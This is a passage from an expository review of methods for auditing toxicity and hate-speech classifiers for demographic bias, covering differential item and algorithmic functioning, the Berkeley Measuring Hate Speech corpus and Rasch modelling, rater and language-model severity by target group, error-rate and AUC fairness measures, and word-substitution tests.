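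The clearest example is an existing algorithm that recommends Colombian students for cash payments tied to education. The fair attribute is SISBEN, the country's official poverty index, on which a lower value means greater poverty. The algorithm recommended 59 percent of the girls who were older than usual for their grade, compared with about 75 percent of older boys, younger boys and younger girls. Among the poorest students, the four groups had similar chances of being recommended. As the index rose, the older girls' chances fell rapidly while the others' stayed fairly stable, so the DAF was both nonuniform and interactive. An audit by gender alone would have averaged the older girls with four times as many younger girls.

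In a second analysis of grade retention, with groups defined by race and gender, logistic regression found no interactive DAF at any threshold, but regularized regression, which shrinks weak effects to zero, found it at some. This conflict is hard to interpret because regularized regression had detected interactive DAF less often in simulation. With 500 cases in each of four groups, it detected interactive DAF in less than half of the samples, compared with 80 percent for logistic regression. With 1,000 per group, the rates rose to about 80 percent for regularized regression and 98 percent for logistic regression.

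A moderation auditor may therefore need many hundreds of comments about, for example, Black gay men before a negative result is informative. Auditors who run many such tests usually correct for this with a stricter significance level, but *Beg to DIFfer* (2025) reports that the usual corrections are too strict when identity groups overlap, because the tests are not independent. An algorithm can also search for the groups. *FairTree* (2026), which presents an audit for machine-learning models, describes how psychometricians do this with Rasch trees. The method looks for subpopulations in which the items behave differently and displays them as branches of a decision tree.

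### Matching on the construct

Psychologists who study programs that infer personality or emotion from social media posts and video interviews have arrived at a similar form of matching. Tay, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias*, define such bias as differential functioning of a trained model between subgroups. A biased model may give different scores to people with the same "ground truth", meaning the score it is trained to predict, or it may predict more accurately for one group than for another.

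Tay and colleagues describe four ways to look for bias. A researcher can compare predictions for people at the same ground-truth level, compare the distribution of predictions between groups whose ground-truth distributions are equal, compare accuracy between groups, or test whether the groups need separate regression lines to relate predictions to ground truth. The first and last methods closely resemble the Mantel-Haenszel and logistic-regression procedures, but they use the model's score instead of a yes-or-no decision.

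The other two methods, comparing average scores and comparing accuracy, can mislead. If a model overestimates the toxicity of one group's mild comments and underestimates that of its highly toxic ones, the averages may match despite the bias. Accuracy measured by a correlation depends on how much a group's true scores vary, so a classifier would probably look less accurate on a group whose comments are nearly all mild, even if it scored them the same way as everyone else's.

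Suk and Han match on a fair attribute, meaning whatever justifies a decision, whereas Tay and colleagues match on what the model is supposed to measure. The two can differ for a kindergarten pupil, since test scores may justify a decision that the algorithm learned to make from teachers' past choices. They are often the same for a comment, because the average human rating is both the usual ground truth and an obvious reason to remove the comment. Tay and colleagues warn that ground truth is an observed score and may be unreliable or invalid. They list group differences in the ground truth as a possible source of model bias, but matching on that same ground truth can't reveal those differences.

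Hait's (2026) *aiDIF*, a software package for AI-graded tests, compares AI scores with human scores. It tests whether switching from human to AI scoring shifts the results on an item more for one subgroup than for another. The same comparison could be used in moderation to measure the bias a classifier adds to that of its human raters, but it would not measure the raters' own bias.

### Using test theory to build fairer classifiers

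Minatel, Santos and colleagues at the University of São Paulo (2024) use test theory to improve classifiers instead of auditing them. *Item response theory in sample reweighting to build fairer classifiers* treats simple classifiers as the items and the cases in the training data as the examinees. A case counts as answering an item correctly if that classifier predicts the case's label correctly. There are only four items, all nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case by a vote among the one, three, five or seven most similar cases.

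They fit a standard test model in which the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates weak from strong examinees. Each case gets an "ability" θ, which is low if the four classifiers tend to get it wrong. They then rescale θ to run from 1 to 5 and weight each case by 1/θ when training the final classifier, so the hardest cases count five times as much as the easiest.

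Minatel and colleagues tested the weights on 12 datasets on subjects such as income, credit, recidivism and survival on the Titanic, but not toxicity. They measured fairness by dividing the lower group's rate by the higher group's, so that 1 means equality. For equalized odds, the average ratio rose from 0.65 without weights to 0.71, compared with 0.68 for an established weighting method. For demographic parity, it rose from 0.63 to 0.69. The macro F1 score, a measure of classification performance, fell by 1.1 to 1.6 points. The gains were uneven, and on a dataset about crack cocaine use, the ratio of true positive rates fell from 0.60 to 0.21.

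This is weak evidence for matching. The weights depend on how hard a case is to classify, and the calculation never uses the demographic group, so it doesn't test for DIF. The test also provides little information about ability. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts its own training data will nearly always be right, because each case is its own nearest neighbour, and an item that almost all respondents answer correctly does little to distinguish between them. In toxicity data, comments that raters mislabeled are likely to be hard to classify, so the method could give the most weight to the raters' mistakes.

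The group's other methods use DIF itself. *Fairness-aware model selection using differential item functioning* (Minatel, Parmezan and colleagues, 2023) uses it to choose between models. *DIF-SR* (Minatel, Parmezan and colleagues, 2024) uses it to set training weights, and reports that these improved demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds together in experiments with 12 datasets and five classification algorithms. *A DIF-Driven Threshold Tuning Method for Improving Group Fairness* (Minatel, Parmezan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose a classifier's threshold after training, and reports a better trade-off between fairness and performance than three competing methods on 15 datasets with six algorithms. These results suggest that DIF can be a useful signal for developers, but they don't show that a DIF audit correctly identifies bias, because the researchers judged success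 by the usual fairness criteria, such as equalized odds.

### Candidate fair attributes for a comment

Suk and Han want auditors to choose the fair attribute, W, based on knowledge of how the decision should work, and to involve the people who design, use and are affected by the algorithm. They haven't proposed a fair attribute for moderation, but three candidates are a comment's average human rating, the policy category it falls under, and whether it contains a threat.

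The average rating is the easiest to defend in principle. If toxicity means that a comment is likely to drive people out of a discussion, readers' reactions are the right evidence. A defender would have to show that each comment has enough raters for a stable average, and that raters apply the same standard whichever group a comment mentions. The second requirement is difficult because W must depend only on unprotected features, and someone who rates "I am a gay man" has read the protected feature. The average rating is also usually the label the classifier was trained on. A classifier that reproduced the average ratings perfectly would show no DAF on this match, however prejudiced the raters were. The kindergarten study avoided this problem because its fair attribute came from tests and its training label came from schools' decisions.

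Policy categories, such as "insult", "slur" or "harassment", have the advantage that a website has announced them as its grounds for removal. The defender would need moderators to assign the categories without seeing the classifier's decision, and evidence that they do so consistently across groups. The categories would also have to be narrow enough that the comments in each one are about equally bad. If "insult" covers everything from "silly" to sustained abuse, and one group's insults are mostly mild, the audit could find DAF in a fair classifier or miss it in a biased one. The defender would also have to justify the policy itself. Under a rule against slurs, a gay man who uses one affectionately about himself matches a stranger who uses it as an attack. If the classifier flags both, it shows no DAF, although many people would say it has treated the gay man unfairly.

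Almost everyone agrees that a threat is a good reason to remove a comment, and raters can probably recognize threats more consistently than they can judge degrees of rudeness. But toxicity classifiers also flag comments for many other reasons. Suppose that, in the three-band example, every comment in the high band contains a threat and no others do. Matching on toxicity band gave an odds ratio of 2.1. For the same comments and classifier decisions, matching on whether a comment contains a threat gives 3.6, only slightly below the unmatched 3.8. Matching on threats leaves most of the difference in toxicity between the groups uncorrected, so a defender of this view would have to argue that nothing else about a comment can justify a flag.

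Matching on all three at once would create 60 combinations (five rating bands, six policy categories and a yes-or-no threat variable), many of which would probably lack comments from one or both groups. Adding attributes can also hide bias if one of them is a proxy for group membership. Suk and Han suggest that auditors with little knowledge of the subject could choose attributes by how much they improve prediction, but this is risky in content moderation. If a classifier over-flags African American English, dialect spellings will predict its flags well, and matching on them as a fair attribute would hide the disparity the auditor is looking for.

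Suk and Han themselves say that an algorithm with DAF is only potentially unfair, and that auditors also need non-technical methods. Their earlier paper compares DAF with DIF, which they call necessary but not sufficient for bias. DAF is necessary for bias only if W is right.

DAF also doesn't show what causes a disparity. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) makes the same point about DIF, where "gender" may stand in for something like familiarity with basketball. Switching to error rates wouldn't solve this, since *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) holds that equalized odds and DIF can detect disparities but not explain them. An auditor who found DAF against African American authors would still have to work out whether the classifier was reacting to dialect, topic or quoted slurs, since each would need a different remedy.

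## The view that comments must first be measured on a hate speech scale

The average human rating of a comment depends on how bad the comment is, how strict its raters were, and how they understood the question. Supporters of a second view want to separate these influences before comparing groups. They ask raters several questions about each comment and use a statistical model to place it on a continuous scale of hatefulness. An auditor can then match comments by their position on this scale, much as test makers match examinees by ability.

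Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) built a hate speech scale in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. They object to yes-or-no labels because hate speech comes in degrees, and compare these labels to a weather forecast that gives only the chances of "hot" and "cold". Their main goal was to train a program to predict the continuous score, but they also planned to run DIF analyses on the survey questions. For example, a DIF analysis of the question about respect could reveal whether raters judge comments in a racial dialect disrespectful more often than other comments at the same point on the scale. If they do, the researchers could reword the question, or an auditor could purify the score used to match comments by dropping the question from it.

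### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The Berkeley work produced the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. It contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, labeled by 11,143 crowd workers (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, 2022).

Kennedy and colleagues first defined what the scale should measure by setting out eight levels. Calls for genocide are at the top, followed by threats of violence, dehumanization, hostility, bias, neutral speech, "counterspeech" that opposes hate, and supportive speech. They then chose ten questions, or items, to tell the levels apart. In the table, an item's difficulty is how hateful a comment must be before raters tend to give a high answer to that item.

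| Item | What the rater judges | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | How negative the comment is | −2.62 |
| Respect | How disrespectful it is toward the group | −2.26 |
| Attack or defend | Whether it attacks or defends the group | −1.10 |
| Insult | Whether it insults the group | −0.94 |
| Status | Whether it presents the group as inferior | −0.51 |
| Dehumanize | Whether it dehumanizes the group, for example by comparing it to an animal | 0.61 |
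| Humiliate | Whether it humiliates the group | 0.63 |
| Hate speech | Whether it meets a written definition of hate speech | 0.86 |
| Violence | Whether it calls for violence against the group | 2.22 |
| Genocide | Whether it calls for killing a large part of the group | 3.11 |

The order is roughly what one would expect. Many comments are negative about a group without calling for violence, but the reverse is rare.

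Less than 1 percent of online comments are hate speech, so a random sample would have contained very little of it. Kennedy and colleagues used a preliminary model to find comments that were likely to be hateful or supportive and sampled more of those. They avoided filtering by slurs or hashtags because keyword searches can introduce bias.

Each rater received 20 new comments and six from a small reference set that the researchers had chosen to represent different levels of the scale. Four raters saw each new comment, while each reference comment received between 500 and 1,200 ratings. These overlaps link all the raters into one network, in which no two points are more than six steps apart. Without the links, the researchers could not tell whether a rater who gave low ratings was hard to shock or had received mild comments.

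### The many-facet Rasch model

The model that turns the answers into a scale is called the many-facet Rasch model. Its "facets" are the comment, the item and the rater:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability that a rater gives answer k, such as "strongly agree", and p_(k−1) is the probability of the next lower answer, such as "agree". The left side is therefore the log odds of the higher of two neighboring answers. It depends on four terms:

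- θ is the comment's position on the scale. A more hateful comment has a higher θ.
- δ is the item's difficulty.
- α is the rater's severity, meaning how much hatefulness the rater needs to see before giving a higher answer. A severe rater therefore flags less, which is the opposite of what the word suggests.
- τ_k is the threshold for moving from answer k − 1 to answer k.

All four are measured in logits. Raising θ by one logit multiplies the odds of the higher answer by e, or about 2.7, and raising severity by one logit divides them by e.

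One of the reference comments swears at an immigrant and orders the person to learn the language. Kennedy and colleagues estimate its θ at 1.18. The hate speech item has a difficulty of 0.86. If we treat it as a yes-or-no question, it has only one threshold, which we can set to zero. For a rater with severity α = 0, the log odds of a "yes" are then 1.18 − 0.86 = 0.32, a probability of 58 percent. The log odds fall to −0.68 (34 percent) for a severe rater with α = 1 and rise to 1.32 (79 percent) for a lenient rater with α = −1.

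If four severe raters happened to receive this comment, its average label would look like that of a comment one logit milder. The model can correct for this because it estimates those raters' severity from everything else they rated. Raters can therefore disagree about a comment without distorting the measurement, as long as each is consistent. Kennedy and colleagues excluded raters whose answers were too erratic or too uniform, who rarely noticed that a comment mentioned a group, or who failed other checks. This removed 31.6 percent of the raters and left 7,619.

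The scale also covers harmless comments that mention an identity. "I'm bi. And a good listener if you need a friend" has a θ of −2.99, far below any of the hateful examples. "I am a gay man" would presumably have a similar θ. If a classifier flagged such comments more often than comments with the same θ that mention Christians, an auditor who matched on θ would find the difference.

The Rasch model is deliberately simple. More flexible models let some items distinguish between mild and hateful comments more sharply than others do, but Kennedy and colleagues rejected them because they also allow the items' difficulty ranking to change from one comment to the next. When answers don't fit a Rasch model, its users revise the questions instead of the equation, so Kennedy and colleagues merged some answer options that raters couldn't tell apart consistently. After that, all ten items fitted acceptably,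 and the reliability of the comment scores was 0.94, where 1 would mean no measurement error. The scale separates neighboring levels less well. Hostile and dehumanizing reference comments had similar average scores, as did violent and genocidal ones.

The model also assumes that each rater is equally severe toward every comment. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls this assumption potentially unrealistic, because a rater's bias may depend on what is being rated. Suppose a rater is average overall but quick to see hate in comments about one religion. The rater's α is close to zero, so the model makes almost no correction, and the rater's extra severity toward those comments goes into their θ. Adjusting for severity removes a rater's general strictness but leaves in any prejudice about particular groups, which matters most in a bias audit.

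### Human raters and their own groups

Differential rater functioning (DRF) occurs when a rater's severity varies by group, such as the group a comment targets. It is the counterpart of DIF for raters instead of test questions. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) looked for DRF in the Berkeley corpus with three techniques.

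The first, called separated measurements, fitted the model twice, once to 19,686 ratings of comments that target Black people and once to 7,333 ratings of comments that target white people. The item difficulties stayed fixed so that both fits used the same scale. Each of the 4,276 raters who had rated both kinds of comment therefore had two severities. The difference between the two severities is the rater's "lean", which is positive if the rater sees hate more readily in comments that target Black people.

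The median lean was 0.35 for Black raters and −0.03 for white raters. In terms of odds, Black raters were 1.42 times as likely to choose the higher of two neighboring answers when a comment targeted Black people as when it targeted white people, with the other facets held constant. For white raters the figure was 0.97. (One sentence in the paper calls both groups "more lenient" toward comments about themselves, but its figures and abstract show the opposite.)

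The model estimates the comments' positions separately in each fit, so a lean is relative to the other raters in the pool. White raters were the largest group and influenced the average most, so their median would probably be close to zero whether or not they were even-handed. The medians therefore don't show that white raters were even-handed and Black raters were not. The gap of 0.38 logits between the two groups is more informative than either median.

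Leans also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not by income or education. Liberal, non-religious, female and queer raters saw hate in Black-targeting comments more readily than conservative, Christian, male and straight raters did. Black identity was only weakly correlated with these four traits, so the racial composition of the groups doesn't explain the pattern.

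The second technique adds an interaction term to the equation for each rater and target group, which adjusts the rater's severity when a comment targets that group. Most of these terms were statistically indistinguishable from zero, which isn't surprising because each rater had judged only about six relevant comments. Among the raters whose terms were significant at the 10 percent level, white raters tended to be less sensitive to comments targeting Black people, and Black raters to comments targeting white people. Several hundred of the 4,276 raters would reach that level by chance for each target group, but chance wouldn't explain the difference between white and Black raters. The two techniques largely agreed on individual raters, with a correlation of 0.77.

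The third technique estimates a group-level term for each combination of rater race and target race, using eight racial groups for each. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were significantly more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own group. The results for Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander raters were not significant. Small samples may explain this for the last two groups, but there were plenty of Latino raters. Most of the terms for raters judging comments about other groups were small and not significant.

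These effects are real but small compared with what the raters had in common. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (Ostrowicki and Plisiecki, 2026) reanalyzed the corpus and found that the wording that predicted a high hate score differed by rater race, but these differences accounted for only 1.9 percent of the variance that the shared pattern left unexplained.

### Nine language models on the human scale

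Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the same approach to language models, and their study is the closest existing test of automated raters. They had nine models answer all ten questions for each comment, as a human rater would. Four were closed (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and five had openly available weights (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5).

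Sachdeva and Boudol compared the models with people by putting both on a common scale. They held each comment's θ and each item's δ at the values estimated from human ratings, called anchors, and estimated only the models' severities and the answer thresholds from the models' answers. A language model that rated like an average human would have a severity near zero.

All nine models were less severe than the median human, meaning they more readily judged comments to be hateful. Their severity estimates, based on 70 heavily rated reference comments, ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.4's odds of giving the higher of two neighboring answers were 1.2 times those of a rater with zero severity, and Llama's were 3.6 times as high as that rater's. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, and therefore closer to people. The correlation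 between severity and a general index of capability was 0.52.

A single severity score for each model hides large differences between questions. Every model was more likely to call a comment hate speech than its overall severity would predict, but most were less likely to say that a comment dehumanized a group or called for violence or genocide. When a comment told an immigrant to learn the language, 65 percent of the human raters called it dehumanizing, but only 22 percent of the models did. When a comment concerned violence against disabled people, about 88 percent of both groups called it violent, but 75 percent of the people and 11 percent of the models called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol think that the models read the questions about extreme content more literally, and apply the "hate speech" label to almost any negative language near the name of a group. They suspect that safety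 training causes this broad use of the label.

Most models became more severe when Sachdeva and Boudol changed the question order, putting the genocide question first and the sentiment question last. The change was significant for the four least capable models and largest for GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of giving a higher answer fell by nearly half. An auditor who changed the question order between audits could mistake the effect for a change in the model.

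#### Disordered answer scales

Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted the model to the machines' answers alone, without human anchors, to see whether the five-point answer scales worked. On a working scale, each step up takes more hatefulness than the one before, so the threshold between "agree" and "strongly agree" is higher than the one between "disagree" and "neither". If a threshold is lower than the one before it, the steps are disordered, and the answer between them is not the most likely one at any level of hatefulness.

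The thresholds for sentiment, respect, humiliation, and attack or defend were in order. Insult and status each had one disordered step. The thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide followed no general order. People also had trouble with the genocide scale, which was eventually reduced to two answer options.

Agreement between raters, the usual check on rating quality, would not have revealed this. On the violence item, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 for the nine models and 0.70 for the human raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An auditor who kept all five answers to the violence question and treated them as evenly spaced could get misleading results. After merging answers as the corpus's creators had for human raters, Sachdeva and Boudol found that scores from the models' own scale correlated at 0.92 with the human scores.

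#### Results by target group

To test for demographic bias, Sachdeva and Boudol needed more comments than the reference set provides. They used 5,990 comments, each rated by at least four people, at least three quarters of whom agreed on a single target group. The comments covered 14 target groups, defined by gender, race or ethnicity, religion, and sexuality. With nine models, this gave 126 interaction terms, each adjusting one model's severity toward comments about one group.

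Of the 126 terms, 82 were significant. The paper's charts mark significance starting at the 10 percent level, where about 13 terms would be significant by chance alone. Sensitivity to the target group is therefore widespread, but the differences are not necessarily large, because most terms were estimated from thousands of answers and even small differences can be significant in samples that size.

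The paper reports the terms as odds ratios, and a ratio above 1 means that the model sees hate less readily in comments about that group. (The 2022 study of human raters used the opposite convention.) Four patterns stand out:

| Comments that target | Odds ratios | How readily the models saw hate |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | Below 1 for all nine models | More readily |
| Jewish people | Below 1 for most models | More readily |
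| Gay people | Generally above 1, most of them significant | Less readily |
| Black people | Generally above 1 for the more capable models, below 1 for all the less capable ones | Less readily for the former, more readily for the latter |

Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the most significant terms. Averaging over models would hide the split for Black-targeting comments, because the two halves would partly cancel.

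### Reading the interaction terms

An interaction term describes how a model's severity toward comments about a particular group differs from its overall severity. If a model has an overall severity of −1.0 and an odds ratio of 1.35 for comments about gay people, its severity toward those comments is −1.0 + ln 1.35 = −0.7. It still rates them as hateful more readily than a person of average severity does, but by a smaller margin than for other comments. An odds ratio above 1 therefore means that the model is less sensitive to hate speech against this group than against others, relative to the human scale. It doesn't mean that the model misses hate speech that people would catch.

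The human scale may be wrong. If the raters who calibrated it underestimated the hatefulness of comments about Muslims by 0.3 logits, a language model that judged every comment correctly would get an odds ratio of e^−0.3 = 0.74 for Muslims and appear oversensitive. It would get the same ratio if the raters were right and the model overestimated the comments' hatefulness by the same amount. The study therefore shows that human and model ratings differ, but not which are right.

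The human results suggest one way the scale could be biased. If raters see hate more readily in comments about their own group, a pool with few Muslims will give comments about Muslims lower scores than a pool with many. Muslims are a small minority in the United States, where Kennedy and colleagues recruited their raters, so this might explain why all nine models had ratios below 1 for Muslims. But gay people are a minority too, and their ratios are generally above 1. At least one of the two patterns must have another cause, such as the models' training.

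Comparisons between language models depend less on the accuracy of the human scores. If the human scores for comments about a group are all too low by the same amount, every model's term for that group shifts equally, and the differences between models stay the same. Such an error could explain why all the models depart from the human scores in the same direction for comments about Muslims, but not why the more capable and less capable models differ from each other for comments about Black people.

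Which side is right depends on whose judgment should set the scale. Sachdeva and colleagues use the term "sensitivity" instead of "annotator bias" because they think there is no true rating for a rater to depart from. They would like majority-group raters to become as sensitive as minority raters, who have more experience of the abuse. An auditor who agreed could recalibrate the scale using only raters from the group that each comment targets, and check whether the interaction terms shrink. But most comments in the present corpus have only four raters, which would leave too few such ratings for most groups.

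### Adding a toxicity classifier

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that established frameworks for automated scoring treat the machine as one more rater, whose agreement, severity and fairness developers must demonstrate. Researchers could add a toxicity classifier to the Berkeley corpus as a rater on the same terms. The simplest way would be to run it on the comments and use each comment's θ as the matching variable in the logistic regression described earlier, with the classifier's flag as the outcome and the comment's target group as the grouping variable. Since θ comes only from human ratings, the matching would not depend on the classifier being tested.

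This would work only for target groups, because the corpus doesn't record who wrote the comments. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that raters from outside a group may mistake its members' affectionate use of a slur for hate speech. The comment's θ would then be too high, and a classifier that made the same mistake would appear unbiased.

A more basic difficulty is that hatefulness and toxicity are different. Raters who found no identity group in a comment skipped most of the ten questions, so the scale provides little information about comments that merely swear at another user. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity covers those comments too. Kennedy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between Perspective's toxicity score and their hate speech score, compared with 0.84 for their own best models. Two comments with the same θ can therefore differ in toxicity, for instance because one contains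 more profanity. If comments about one group contained more profanity at every level of hatefulness, the audit would find DIF in a classifier that was working as its developers intended. A proper audit of a toxicity classifier would need a toxicity scale, with its own levels and questions.

### The cost of a scale, and scales for other constructs

Building a hate speech scale would be expensive. The Berkeley raters received $7 each, and the median rater took 49 minutes. For 11,143 raters, that comes to about $78,000 and roughly 9,000 hours of work, not counting fees, the pilot study or the researchers' time. About $25,000 of that money went to raters whose answers Kennedy and colleagues later excluded. Sachdeva and Boudol, who favor the method, acknowledge that it adds substantial overhead.

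Reusing an existing scale is less work for an auditor, since adding a new automated rater requires only its answers for comments that already have scores. But the Berkeley comments are in English and date from 2019. Kennedy and colleagues note that they include none of the racist language that appeared with COVID-19, so an audit based on them could miss bias in how a classifier handles newer slurs.

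Researchers have begun to use the model for other constructs. *VetScore* (2026) applies it to the potential harm of claims in answers to veterinary questions, and finds that annotators disagreed mostly because they used the rating scale differently, not because they scored inconsistently. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to the quality of summaries, with separate models for human raters and language models. Both suggest that the approach can be used for new subjects once someone has written suitable questions, though neither is a bias audit.

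A study from Italy casts doubt on whether one scale is enough. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) had ten people label the same 3,000 social media comments about immigration as racist or not. The number of comments each rater labeled racist ranged from 379 to 1,575. A Rasch model would treat this as a difference in severity along a single scale. Cucco and colleagues used a more flexible model that infers the number of scales from the data, and they found two, one shared by six raters and the other by four. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60, and the disagreements were concentrated in comments that mixed political opinion with possible hostility.

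The ten raters had similar social backgrounds, so adjusting for demographic group would probably not have removed the split. Ten people are too few to show how common such splits are. But if such splits are common in hate speech ratings, two comments may match on one scale but not the other, and a classifier could show DIF on only one of them.

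## The view that error rates and word substitution are the better audit

*Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* (2026), published online in *Psychometrika* in April, accepts that DIF and separation share the idea of comparing groups after holding something constant, but denies that the two are strict parallels. Its objection is that an exam question helps determine the total score on which testers match examinees, while a classifier's flag plays no part in determining how toxic a comment is.

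On this view, an answer to an exam question is evidence of the examinee's ability, and testers look for DIF to check whether that evidence means the same thing in both groups. This is a check for bias inside the test. A classifier's decision is a prediction of something separate from it, such as whether a student will drop out of college, so an auditor checks whether predictions relate to the outcome in the same way in both groups. The outcome is also usually an observable yes-or-no fact, whereas ability is continuous and testers have to estimate it.

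Both questions have a long history in testing. In the 1960s, researchers mostly asked whether test scores predicted later performance equally well for every group, and they turned to individual test questions only from the late 1970s. In 1973, Cole proposed that people capable of doing a job satisfactorily should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. This requires equal true positive rates, a criterion that computer scientists named decades later.

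The objection shows that "DIF" means something different when the outcome is a flag, but not that the procedures stop working. Mantel and Haenszel designed theirs for studies of disease, where researchers match people on age, which doesn't depend on whether they are ill. The example of the student is also a poor fit for toxicity, because nobody can wait and observe whether a comment was "really" toxic. The article itself warns that the true status may be a latent variable. Psychologists also disagree about what counts as differential functioning. Tay and colleagues include unequal accuracy between groups, so for them a gap in error rates is one sign of measurement bias.

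An auditor who accepts the objection can use two simpler methods. One is to compare how often the classifier flags harmless comments and misses toxic ones in each group. The other is to change only the name of the group in a sentence and see whether the score changes.

### Mantel-Haenszel with two bands

The first method is closely related to the Mantel-Haenszel procedure. Suppose an auditor matches comments on a yes-or-no human label, so that there are only two bands, non-toxic and toxic. The shares of comments flagged in these bands are the false positive rate (FPR) and the true positive rate (TPR). With f for the focal group and r for the reference group, the odds ratios in the two bands are

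OR₀ = [FPR_f / (1 − FPR_f)] ÷ [FPR_r / (1 − FPR_r)]

OR₁ = [TPR_f / (1 − TPR_f)] ÷ [TPR_r / (1 − TPR_r)]

and the Mantel-Haenszel ratio is their weighted average:

α = (w₀OR₀ + w₁OR₁) ÷ (w₀ + w₁)

The weight w in each band is r₁f₀ / N, where r₁ is the number of flagged reference comments, f₀ is the number of unflagged focal comments, and N is the number of comments in the band. If separation holds, both odds ratios are 1, and so is α. The Mantel-Haenszel chi-square therefore tests separation, with the human label as the truth.

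A value of 1 doesn't prove separation, however, because the two odds ratios can cancel each other out. They do in the earlier two-band example if we read its bands as non-toxic and toxic. Both error rates are twice as high for the focal group (40 percent against 20), yet α is exactly 1.

The cancellation was exact only because both bands were the same size. With the same error rates, α would be 2.2 if 8 percent of each group's comments were toxic and 0.45 if 92 percent were. An auditor could therefore report bias against the focal group, no bias, or bias in its favor, depending on the share of toxic comments in the sample.

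Since toxic comments are rare on most websites, α mainly reflects false positives. Suppose that 8 percent of comments are toxic and the false positive rate is 20 percent for both groups, but the classifier misses 40 percent of toxic comments about the focal group and 20 percent of those about the reference group. Then α is 0.91, or 0.23 on the delta scale, which ETS would class as negligible. That would be a serious failure for an audit of whether a classifier protects a group from abuse.

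Logistic regression with an interaction term avoids the problem, but with a yes-or-no label it only restates the four error rates as odds. Supporters of error rates are right about this case. An auditor whose only matching variable is a binary label should report the gap in false positives and the gap in missed toxic comments separately. DIF methods can add information when the matching variable is finer than "toxic" or "not toxic".

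Equal error rates can also conflict with the reasonable demand that flags be equally reliable for every group. For example, a classifier might satisfy separation by catching 80 percent of toxic comments and wrongly flagging 5 percent of harmless ones in each of two groups. If 28 percent of comments about the first group are toxic, compared with 8 percent about the second, then 14 percent of the flags in the first group are mistakes, compared with 42 percent in the second. Someone whose comment the site has just removed may care more about the share of flags that are mistaken than about the error rates. Matching on toxicity, as DIF does, doesn't resolve this conflict.

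### Measures that don't depend on a threshold

Error rates, like DIF results, change with the threshold a website chooses. In 2019, Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed five measures that use the classifier's scores directly. Three are versions of the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 1 means the classifier ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

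The three versions draw the toxic and non-toxic comments from different places. "Background" comments are those that don't mention the group.

| Measure | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | A low value points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | Confusion within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Mention the group | Background | False positives for the group |
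| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Background | Mention the group | Missed toxic comments about the group |

Eight invented scores show how they work:

| | Non-toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.90 |
| Mention the group | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.95 |

Within the group, both toxic comments score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1, since 0.85 and 0.95 are above 0.10 and 0.30. The BPSN AUC compares the group's harmless comments (0.50 and 0.80) with toxic background comments (0.70 and 0.90). It is 0.75, because one of the four pairs is in the wrong order: the harmless comment at 0.80 scores higher than the toxic one at 0.70. No single threshold would work for this website, because any threshold that spares that harmless comment would also let through the toxic one.

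The AUCs can miss a bias that affects decisions. If harmless comments score 0.45 when they mention the group and 0.20 when they don't, and every toxic comment scores above 0.70, all three AUCs equal 1. A site with a threshold of 0.40 would still flag every harmless comment that mentions the group.

The other two measures, called average equality gaps, would detect this shift. The positive gap is one half minus the probability that a toxic background comment scores higher than a toxic comment about the group. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither tends to score higher. In the table, the background comment scores higher in one of the four toxic pairs, so the positive gap is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The negative gap is the same measure for non-toxic comments. The background comment never scores higher in those pairs, so the negative gap is 0.5, the largest possible value. These two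 measures are the closest to DIF because they compare comments with the same label.

All five measures can miss a difference in how widely two groups' scores are spread. Borkan and colleagues simulated a classifier that separated toxic from non-toxic comments and gave every group the same average scores, but spread one group's scores more widely around those averages. None of the measures detected any bias, because differences in opposite directions cancel, as they do in the Mantel-Haenszel ratio. The simplest safeguard is to plot the two groups' scores.

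### Swapping one word

Counterfactual substitution requires no human label. The auditor takes a sentence that names a group, replaces the name with that of another group, and compares the two scores. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, used the method in an audit of five commercial moderation services. They illustrate it with the sentence "Being ... is fun", and the scores here are averages over the services:

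| Group named | Score | Comparison group | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.42 | Christian | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Jewish | 0.40 | Christian | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.31 | Straight | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Female | 0.16 | Male | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Black | 0.31 | White | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Latinx | 0.24 | White | 0.33 | 0.09 |
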